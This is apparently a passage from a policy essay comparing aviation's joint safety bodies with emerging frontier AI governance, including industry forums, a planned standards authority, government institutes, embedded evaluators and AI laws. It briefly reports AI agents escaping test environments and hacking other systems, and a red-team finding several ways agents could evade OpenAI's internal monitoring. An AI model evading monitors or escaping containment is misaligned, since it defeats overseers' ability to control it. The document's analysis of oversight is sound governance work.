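CAST did study a problem related to the MAX crashes. From 2010, a team of 20 specialists examined accidents in which crews lost track of their aircraft's position or speed, and one of the team's leaders was a Boeing expert on human performance, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Meanwhile, other Boeing staff were designing MCAS around an optimistic estimate of how quickly pilots would react. CAST worked from past accidents and incidents, so its data could not cover a system that had not yet flown.

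CAST's US figures cover only Part 121 airlines, so they did not include the two MAX crashes. Both happened in the FAA's 2019 fiscal year. If they had happened to US airlines, the 346 deaths among roughly a billion people carried would have meant a rate of about 35 per 100 million, several times the FAA's limit. American, Southwest and United were flying 72 MAX aircraft when the FAA grounded them. Their passengers had been exposed to the same design, but the danger did not show up in the US accident record.

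CAST also studies foreign accidents, but judging the American system by deaths on American airlines leaves out the harm that American-built aircraft cause elsewhere.

### The case for keeping CAST as it is

CAST's defenders can reply that its founders built it for hazards that all airlines share, such as high ground, ice and stalls. Airlines do not compete over these, so they can compare mistakes openly. Boeing, however, would not show the software for an unreleased design to a group that includes Airbus, and if CAST had a say in certification, competitors would have a reason to obstruct each other's aircraft. Binding law also applied throughout, and CAST's 2003 plan asked for a rule on training.

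This reply is convincing for the 737 MAX, where the FAA was responsible for checking the design, but less so for Colgan. Loss of control was within CAST's remit, and the team had foreseen that some airlines might not pay for the training, but it could not make them pay while the FAA's rule was years late.

Outside pressure also had a serious weakness, because Congress acted only after people had died. In 2003 the NTSB had asked the FAA to study low-airspeed alarms, and the FAA had still not reported back when Flight 3407 crashed.

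## Joint and industry-only safety bodies for advanced AI

The Colgan and 737 MAX reforms came only after people had died. Several writers hope that AI can avoid this pattern by copying aviation's joint safety work early. By December 2026 nobody had set up an AI counterpart of CAST, but developers, governments and independent evaluators had made arrangements that each did part of CAST's work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning their own standards body.

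### Proposals that start from aviation

The most direct proposal came in 2025 from Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* compares the AI industry with the early years of flying, when companies worked on safety separately and mostly reacted to accidents. Higgins suggested a group like CAST in which all AI companies, regulators, academics and other interested parties would look for hazards together. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe answers, and each report would go to both the company and the shared group. The group would also pool data from the AI systems and search it for warning signs, as analysts do with flight recordings.

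A button would collect only the problems users can see. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot can report it, but the developer's staff are much more likely to notice a model that breaks out of a test environment. Higgins describes how aviation protects people who report problems from inside the system, but does not propose the same protection for AI companies' employees. He also does not say who would act if a company ignored the group.

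In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) compared aviation with nuclear power and drew four lessons from each, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. From these lessons they developed five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. They concluded that voluntary work can reduce the risks of frontier AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources, without burdening them excessively. Both aviation and nuclear power also have national regulators that can shut down an operator, so the paper provides stronger evidence about what voluntary work adds to regulation than about what it can do alone.

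A third proposal, in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), is modelled on the European law under which people in civil aviation must report safety occurrences, and organisations and authorities exchange the information. The paper says the comparison is limited because AI changes so quickly that what a pre-release audit has to assess keeps changing, and because experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

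### What developers have agreed among themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum writes guidance. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers test whether a model could increase risks to the public, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack. The forum presents it as a snapshot of emerging practice across the field. In its *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations, the forum acknowledged that the science of measuring AI safety was still fairly immature. In 2025 its members also agreed to share some information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

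The forum resembles the industry group that came before CAST in 1997, except that the pilots' union helped found the aviation group. The forum's members can ignore its guidance, and it has no regulator as a partner.

Each developer also writes its own safety policy. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the independent evaluator METR. The policies METR first studied, in August 2024, all used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, but each developer set its own thresholds.

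On 29 September 2026 the White House added a joint promise, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. The six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

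### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, which would have to pay for skilled staff and a great deal of computing power.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body before then, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

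The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan, the body's standards would cover how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and how independent auditors are certified. In late September, its enforcement powers were still unclear.

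Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and a firm that deals with the public generally has to belong. FINRA works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body without government oversight would have no regulator to approve its rules or overturn its penalties, and a developer that disliked its standards could presumably leave.

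The plan has critics inside and outside the industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome, but his concern is reasonable because a test that is cheap for Google may be too expensive for a small developer. Bill Gates's criticism was that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

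The government may still get a role. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The task force started work that month with a 120-day limit, which puts the end in early 2027. It also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

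In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will also require work with other groups, including the government. The aviation commissions of 1997 took a similar position. They wanted a partnership but left the FAA's powers intact.

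### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are most suspicious of agreements that limit what customers can buy, because cartels raise prices by limiting supply. They are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards, which can help customers and leave each company free to decide when to sell. An AI safety body could easily set a standard that also limits supply, because members who agree that a model must pass a certain test before release also agree to withhold any model that fails.

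When Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement, so similar public statements may not be enough. But even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers nervous about what its safety staff discuss with rivals.

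Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

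A regulator with rule-making powers would reduce the legal risk of cooperation among competitors. Competitors may generally lobby the government together, and a company that obeys a binding rule is not making a deal with its rivals. CAST could therefore recommend that the FAA require some pilot training, leaving the decision to the FAA. Without such a regulator, the Standards Authority would have to rely on agreements among the companies themselves, which carry more legal risk.

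### Government institutes without powers to compel

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it cannot compel companies to share their models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns that the institute's access has been under threat.

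On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it would work with developers and others on best practice. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute argued that AI had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge during development, and a test just before release comes too late for those. The institute hopes that the agreed practices could later inform formal technical standards, but it does not want to mandate requirements.

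In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee doubted that voluntary cooperation was enough. It praised the institute's expertise but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, and it does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

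New British powers would have limited reach, because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models. The British institute names the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a fellow technical authority. This is apparently the new name of an American government centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator either. NIST's web page *Super intelligence*, updated in September 2026, lists testing, guidelines and standards among its tasks.

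These institutes have begun to write shared guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 with industry leaders and civil society organisations, and completed its first document on good practice in evaluating AI. The document gives governments a common method for testing models but no new right to access them.

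### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two developers gave outsiders much closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

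OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's right to publish about Anthropic is in one way stronger than the NTSB's right to publish pooled airline data. The NTSB needs the consent of the board that runs the data programme, while Anthropic can only remove details from what METR publishes. But the evaluators inside AI companies are private organisations that cannot order changes, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can penalise the bank.

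Some evidence suggests that close access is useful. Two researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. No user or competitor could have seen this fault, and the company corrected it without an order from a regulator.

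### Laws on testing and incident reporting

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the first cases may show how far the powers extend.

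Independent experts drafted the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Developers may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, or demonstrate compliance another way.

California relies more on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, lets developers design their own approach to managing risk but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that the law also gives government bodies ways to check the companies' claims. As passed, SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation. It did not let the state block a model's release.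 New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would build on industry's existing practices and involve its experts from the start, but would keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions. Microsoft also wants lawmakers to create powers in advance to restrict dangerous capabilities, so that they don't have to draft these powers during a crisis.

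Under Microsoft's proposal, companies would have to report certain critical incidents and work with the government to contain them, and they would have legal protection when they share near misses and warning signs. Aviation makes a similar distinction between accidents, which the NTSB investigates publicly, and volunteered reports, which stay confidential. Microsoft has commercial interests here, since it sells other developers' models as well as its own, and the testing rule would apply only to the most advanced models. Still, its proposal shows that at least one developer supports mandatory measures.

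### The nearest arrangement to CAST

| Arrangement | Who writes the norms | Who sees the evidence | Who can compel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government, by consensus | Members and data partners, to different degrees | The FAA |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Each company, which shares some information with other members | Nobody |
| White House accord | The White House and six companies | The companies and their auditors | Nobody, unless it gains legal force |
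| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably the companies and certified auditors | Not settled |
| UK institute's best-practice plan | The institute, developers and others | The institute, if developers agree | Nobody |
| NIST | Government staff, with outside advice | Government testers, if developers agree | Nobody at NIST |
| Embedded evaluators | The company agrees the scope with the evaluators | The evaluators, and the public through their reports | Nobody |
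| SB 53 | The state sets duties, and each developer writes its own framework | State officials, and the public in part | California, within the law's limits |
| EU AI Act | Legislators, with an expert-drafted code | The European Commission | The European Commission |

The British plan is closest to CAST in method. Government specialists and developers would work out voluntary practices together, and a formal standard might follow. The plan lacks a partner like the FAA that can make agreed practices binding. The European code has such a partner in the Commission, but its drafters consulted developers and other groups for a limited period, while CAST is permanent and follows up on its measures.

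The planned Standards Authority has a more ambitious agenda than the British institute and directly involves three leading developers. But under the reported plan it would resemble CAST less than the institute does, because the government would have no seat. It would be more like the industry's 1997 safety group if that group had never merged with the FAA's programme.

Workers are not represented in any of the AI arrangements. In CAST, pilots' and controllers' unions can raise a hazard while their members keep their jobs. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", The Straits Times reported. A former Google DeepMind researcher soon gave a similar warning. The British committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identified.

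Companies that use AI models are also mostly missing from these bodies. Airlines operate the aircraft that Boeing and Airbus build, so they find faults the manufacturers missed and can refuse to buy a product they distrust. Hospitals, banks and power companies could do something similar for AI. AI has no programme like ASIAS to pool their experience with the developers' records, and no independent public body like the NTSB to investigate each serious incident and publish its causes.

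The public may be consulted more than it was in aviation. Trump said the Super Intelligence Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and providers of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Outreach is less than a vote on the norms, but neither of CAST's published membership lists included passengers.

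## Whether a joint team removes the need to build in order to set safety norms

Suppose AI did get a body like CAST, with a regulator, developers, workers and customers as permanent members. People who want safe AI could then hope to influence its norms without working for a company that builds frontier models. The argument has four steps:

1. Good safety norms require knowledge that producers have.
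2. A joint team can give that knowledge to people outside the producing companies.
3. Those people can then change what the team decides.
4. Careful people therefore need not build a technology in order to shape its safety norms.

CAST is the best evidence that a joint team lets organizations help set safety norms without building the product. FAA staff, pilots' unions and NASA all helped choose safety measures for airliners, and none of them sold aircraft. Airlines don't build aircraft either, though they buy and fly them.

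### What producers know

In *The Benefits of Capture*, the legal scholar Reiss (2012) argues that regulated companies usually have information nobody else has. The FAA had more than 50,000 employees at the time, but only about 4,000 were inspectors. Even an agency with unlimited staff would get much of its information second-hand, because the people who do the work see the problems first.

Offshore drilling shows why producers' knowledge is not enough. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, had long technical experience, and the Interior Department adopted many of its standards as federal rules. But the institute was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry representatives told the national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico that the institute's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level almost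 every company could easily reach. No meaningful federal rule covered how to cement a well or test the cement. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap.

Outsiders can also learn a lot without building anything. *After Three Mile Island*, in The Nation, says that activists who opposed the Diablo Canyon and Seabrook nuclear plants had to become expert in each plant's faults and in regulatory law to be credible. A frontier model is harder to study from outside, because the developer decides who sees its training, its internal tests and its unreleased versions.

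### Whether producers share it

Airlines and their staff shared what they knew once the FAA promised not to punish them for it. Reiss cites a count of about 900,000 voluntary reports. Much of the support for these reporting programmes came from pilots.

Reiss suggests that regulators benefit most when the information they need is held at the top and bottom of a company. Workers are exposed to the hazards and senior executives fear a scandal, but middle managers may hide the shortcuts they take to meet their targets. The article has no new data to test this hypothesis. The hypothesis does fit CAST, where companies send senior officials and unions represent pilots and controllers. The pilots' union also has its own programme for analysing safety data, and FAA representatives briefed one of its councils on CAST's work in 2025, according to ALPA (2025).

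AI developers' staff have no such representation. A joint AI team made up only of executives and officials would therefore lack one of CAST's best sources of information.

### What gives a seat its power

The hardest step to defend is that outsiders who have the knowledge can change the decision. For this, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose "tripartism", in which a public interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in their negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

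A trade union can be the third party. In their workplace safety example, an elected union representative accompanies the government inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the inspection and receives the report. If the inspector fails to act on a dangerous machine, the representative can start enforcement action instead. Most Australian states had recently moved towards this arrangement.

CAST gives unions a seat and some of the information, but no power to prosecute an airline. Its members outside industry had other kinds of power. The FAA had legal powers, pilots could withhold reports or strike, and NASA had researchers and its own reporting system. An independent AI safety group that joined a similar team would start with none of these.

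Ayres and Braithwaite expect tripartism to fail where the weaker party lacks a power base and an information base. They suggest public money for technical and legal help, because taking part is expensive. *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of Australia's federation of consumer organisations, which could afford to sit on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. For some other committees, it asked for drafts and minutes so it could step in if consumers' interests were threatened.

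Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism "purely theoretical". A critic replied in *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* that they underestimated how subtly interest groups influence regulation. The third party may come to depend on the companies it is supposed to watch, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for its seat.

### When closeness becomes capture

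Regulatory capture happens when a regulator becomes so close to an industry that it puts the industry's interests ahead of the public's. Joint work increases this risk. People cooperate more readily when they expect to meet again, but repeated meetings also give officials and companies time to become friends or make corrupt deals.

Ayres and Braithwaite use a simple game to show that some closeness between regulator and company can still help. The company either follows the purpose of a rule or cheats, and the regulator is either flexible or strict. Flexibility towards an honest company saves both sides money. But a regulator that ignores the company's costs will be strict even with an honest company, to get slightly more compliance.

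A partly captured regulator gives some weight, *w*, to the company's interests, so it values each outcome at (1 − *w*) times the public benefit plus *w* times the company's benefit. The numbers below are invented. If the company is honest, the public gets 4 and the company gets 4 under a flexible regulator, while the public gets 5 and the company gets 0 under a strict one. If the company cheats, the public gets 0 and the company gets 5 under a flexible regulator, while each gets 2 under a strict one.

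| Weight on the company | Value if honest: flexible, strict | Value if cheating: flexible, strict | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 5 | 0, 2 | Is strict with everyone |
| 0.3 | 4, 3.5 | 1.5, 2 | Is strict only with cheats |
| 0.5 | 4, 2.5 | 2.5, 2 | Is flexible with everyone |

In this example, the best results come when *w* is between 0.2 and 0.4. With other numbers there may be no safe range, because the regulator starts to tolerate cheats before it becomes flexible with honest companies. The game also covers only a single encounter. In repeated encounters, a regulator that responds to each company in kind can get honest cooperation without capture.

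In the model, an outside group can also help by publicly condemning officials who tolerate cheating, which makes tolerance less attractive to them. At a weight of 0.5, condemnation that carries a penalty of more than half a point would make the regulator strict with cheats again.

The FAA has been too close to an airline before. In 2007, many Southwest Airlines aircraft violated an FAA safety order, and some had cracks from metal fatigue. An FAA inspector had warned about the problem as early as 2003, but a supervisor close to the airline's management let the aircraft fly, and FAA staff told Southwest about inspections in advance. Reiss still thinks the FAA's closeness to airlines has probably done more good than harm, partly because crashes draw public attention to both the agency and the airlines. The oil regulator, by contrast, had worked almost unnoticed until its scandals. Reiss also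 expects closeness to work better when there is a credible threat of penalties.

Nuclear power provides some evidence for keeping more distance between government and industry. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines the end of the favourable political and regulatory conditions that the American nuclear industry had enjoyed since 1954, and its results suggest that the change made plants safer.

### Operators who police one another

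After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls this "communitarian" regulation. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

By 2011, INPO was inspecting each of 66 sites every two years, with teams of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5 and revealed the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room, where any executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it immediately. The industry's insurer charged more for badly rated plants and would probably have dropped a company that left INPO.

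A government regulator also backed INPO. Inspectors found persistent problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep at work, and were not satisfied with the company's response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the recovery plan, and several executives lost their jobs. The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but cannot replace it.

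Mutual policing works best against a company that falls behind the others, and is much weaker when every company dislikes the same remedy. European regulators began to require filters on reactor vents after Three Mile Island, but the American industry considered them too expensive, and regulators in the United States and Japan did not require them. Physics Today's *The Past and Future of Nuclear Regulation* reports that when three reactors at Fukushima released unfiltered gas in 2011, the contamination forced about 100,000 people to leave their homes for years. American regulatory staff later estimated that filtered vents would cost $15–20 million per reactor.

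AI developers depend on one another's safety to some extent, since a disaster caused by one could lead to restrictions on all. But most American power companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they did not compete for customers and lost little by helping a weak plant. An AI developer that helps a rival may lose business to it.

### Whether a company must build to earn its seat

CAST decides by consensus, so producers' agreement matters even on a team with strong outside members. A developer could therefore claim that it has to build frontier models to get a seat, and that otherwise less careful companies would hold all the producers' seats.

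The claim is partly right. A company gets a producer's seat by producing, and producers listen to their peers. In the chemical industry's safety programme, pressure from executives of leading companies seems to have had more effect than the formal threat of expulsion. A careful producer may also support strict rules because they stop less careful rivals from undercutting it.

Under consensus, however, a careful company can refuse to endorse a weak norm but cannot impose a strong one on a reluctant company. A regulator with legal powers can impose one without building anything, as the FAA did when it refused to give regional airlines more time to install terrain warnings. The claim also supports, at most, having a few careful producers. It does not show that everyone who cares about safety should join one, or that these producers' influence outweighs any competitive pressure they add.

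The four-step argument therefore needs an extra condition. People outside the producing companies can shape norms if they have legal power, labour power or data that the producers need, but not if they have only knowledge and a seat on the team.

### Which of the airlines' conditions hold for AI

CAST also had favourable conditions that no committee can create just by meeting.

| Condition | US airlines | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Could it be created? |
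|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of harm | Fatal accidents, later fatality risk | No | For some specific harms |
| Repeated accidents to learn from | 43 fatal ones in CAST's categories in 1988–97 | Many smaller harms, but no series of major accidents | Near misses and tests can partly replace them |
| Hazards shared by rivals | High ground, ice, stalls | Mostly yes | Already exists |
| Slow technical change | Aircraft fly for decades | No | Only by slowing development |
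| Independent investigator | NTSB | No | Yes, by law |
| Regulator able to compel | FAA | Yes in the EU, only partly in the US | Yes, by law |
| No competition on safety | Airlines' long-standing choice | No | Partly, through rules that bind everyone |

The AI Incident Database was an attempt to copy aviation's records. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents it held in March 2025, from Tesla crashes to scams with faked videos. Volunteers compile the database mostly from news reports, which rarely explain the technical cause. Its editors have tried to get explanations from the organisations responsible, but have received responses for only 5.8 percent of new incidents.

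In one exception, public investigators published detailed reports after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time. These and other accounts helped a researcher identify 24 sources of risk. The crash was investigated because it was a transport accident. Legislators could give an agency the job of investigating AI incidents.

An agreed measure is harder to create because a false arrest, a cyberattack and a model that deceives its developer have no common unit. Whoever writes the definitions will influence what people learn. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?* makes this point about SAFE, a proposed reporting system for AI incidents, and argues that deciding how to define, classify and investigate incidents is already a form of governance.

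The developers do share hazards. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have both had agents escape from test environments, so a remedy found by one could help the other.

The speed of change may be the most serious difference. CAST could spend years on a remedy because the same aircraft would still be flying. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed notable frontier models as of March 2025, and newer ones had overtaken all of them by the end of 2026. A team that took as long as CAST would often be studying models no longer in use. Remedies for the way companies work, such as monitoring agents or protecting staff who report problems, would last longer than fixes for a particular model.

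Higgins credits aviation with putting safety "out of bounds for competition". RAND, a research organisation, found that competitive pressure and inconsistent practices raise doubts about whether companies can regulate their own security. Airlines had an unusually strong reason to cooperate because a crash makes people afraid of flying in general, whereas a customer harmed by one AI product may switch to another.

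### Choosing remedies and permitting release

Choosing a remedy for a known hazard is different from deciding whether anyone should build or release a system at all. CAST's published plans deal only with remedies, on the assumption that airlines will keep flying. A co-chair of the board that ran the pooled data programme similarly told the Flight Safety Foundation that the data helped CAST "develop effective risk mitigations".

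The FAA certifies and grounds aircraft, and CAST had no vote on the 737 MAX. CAST's published plans don't give the team power to stop a new design.

Other dangerous industries divide the work similarly. Nobody in the United States may build a nuclear plant or drill on the outer continental shelf without federal approval. INPO came closer than CAST to deciding what could operate, because its lowest grade triggered a shutdown. But INPO graded plants the government had already licensed, and by 2011 it had not given the lowest grade since the late 1980s.

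It makes sense to keep the decisions apart because, on a team that works by consensus, a manufacturer would have to agree to the rejection of its own product, and its rivals might approve it in return for the same favour later. The question also involves more than technical knowledge, since the public bears much of the risk and may disagree with the experts about how much is acceptable. Ayres and Braithwaite designed their simplest version of tripartism for carrying out rules a government has already settled, and thought writing the rules would need wider participation.

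CAST's record therefore cannot show that a joint team would give outsiders a say over the release of a dangerous model. Aviation does show that people who don't build a product can decide whether it is released, since the law gives that decision to FAA officials. But those officials rely heavily on the manufacturer's information, which was misleading in the case of the 737 MAX.

### If the first accident is too severe

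CAST could learn from crashes because, terrible as each one was for those involved, aviation continued and investigators could study the wreckage. Even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which led to INPO, was contained by the plant. Bommasani and colleagues warn that without safeguards, powerful AI could cause severe and potentially irreversible harm, though experts disagree about how likely this is.

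CAST's scoring would handle such a risk badly. A kind of accident that has never happened does not appear in the data, so a remedy for it would seem to remove no risk. The severity score in the runway excursion study, which cannot exceed 1, also could not distinguish an accident that killed a hundred people from one that killed a million.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommends using evidence that is available before harm occurs, including modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. Aviation has used similar methods, such as the Volpe reconstructions and the counts of engine cracks, but these started from hazards people had already seen.

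Predictions are also easier to ignore than accidents. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying although its own analysts expected more crashes. An AI regulator would face a harder choice, because its forecast would be less certain and there might be no earlier accident to support it.

Somebody has to build a model before anyone can test it, and a careful company may find a dangerous ability sooner and report it more honestly than its rivals would. But if the danger begins during development, as the British AI Security Institute says some risks now do, building the model also creates part of the risk. Outsiders would need access during training, and a regulator would need the power to stop the work.
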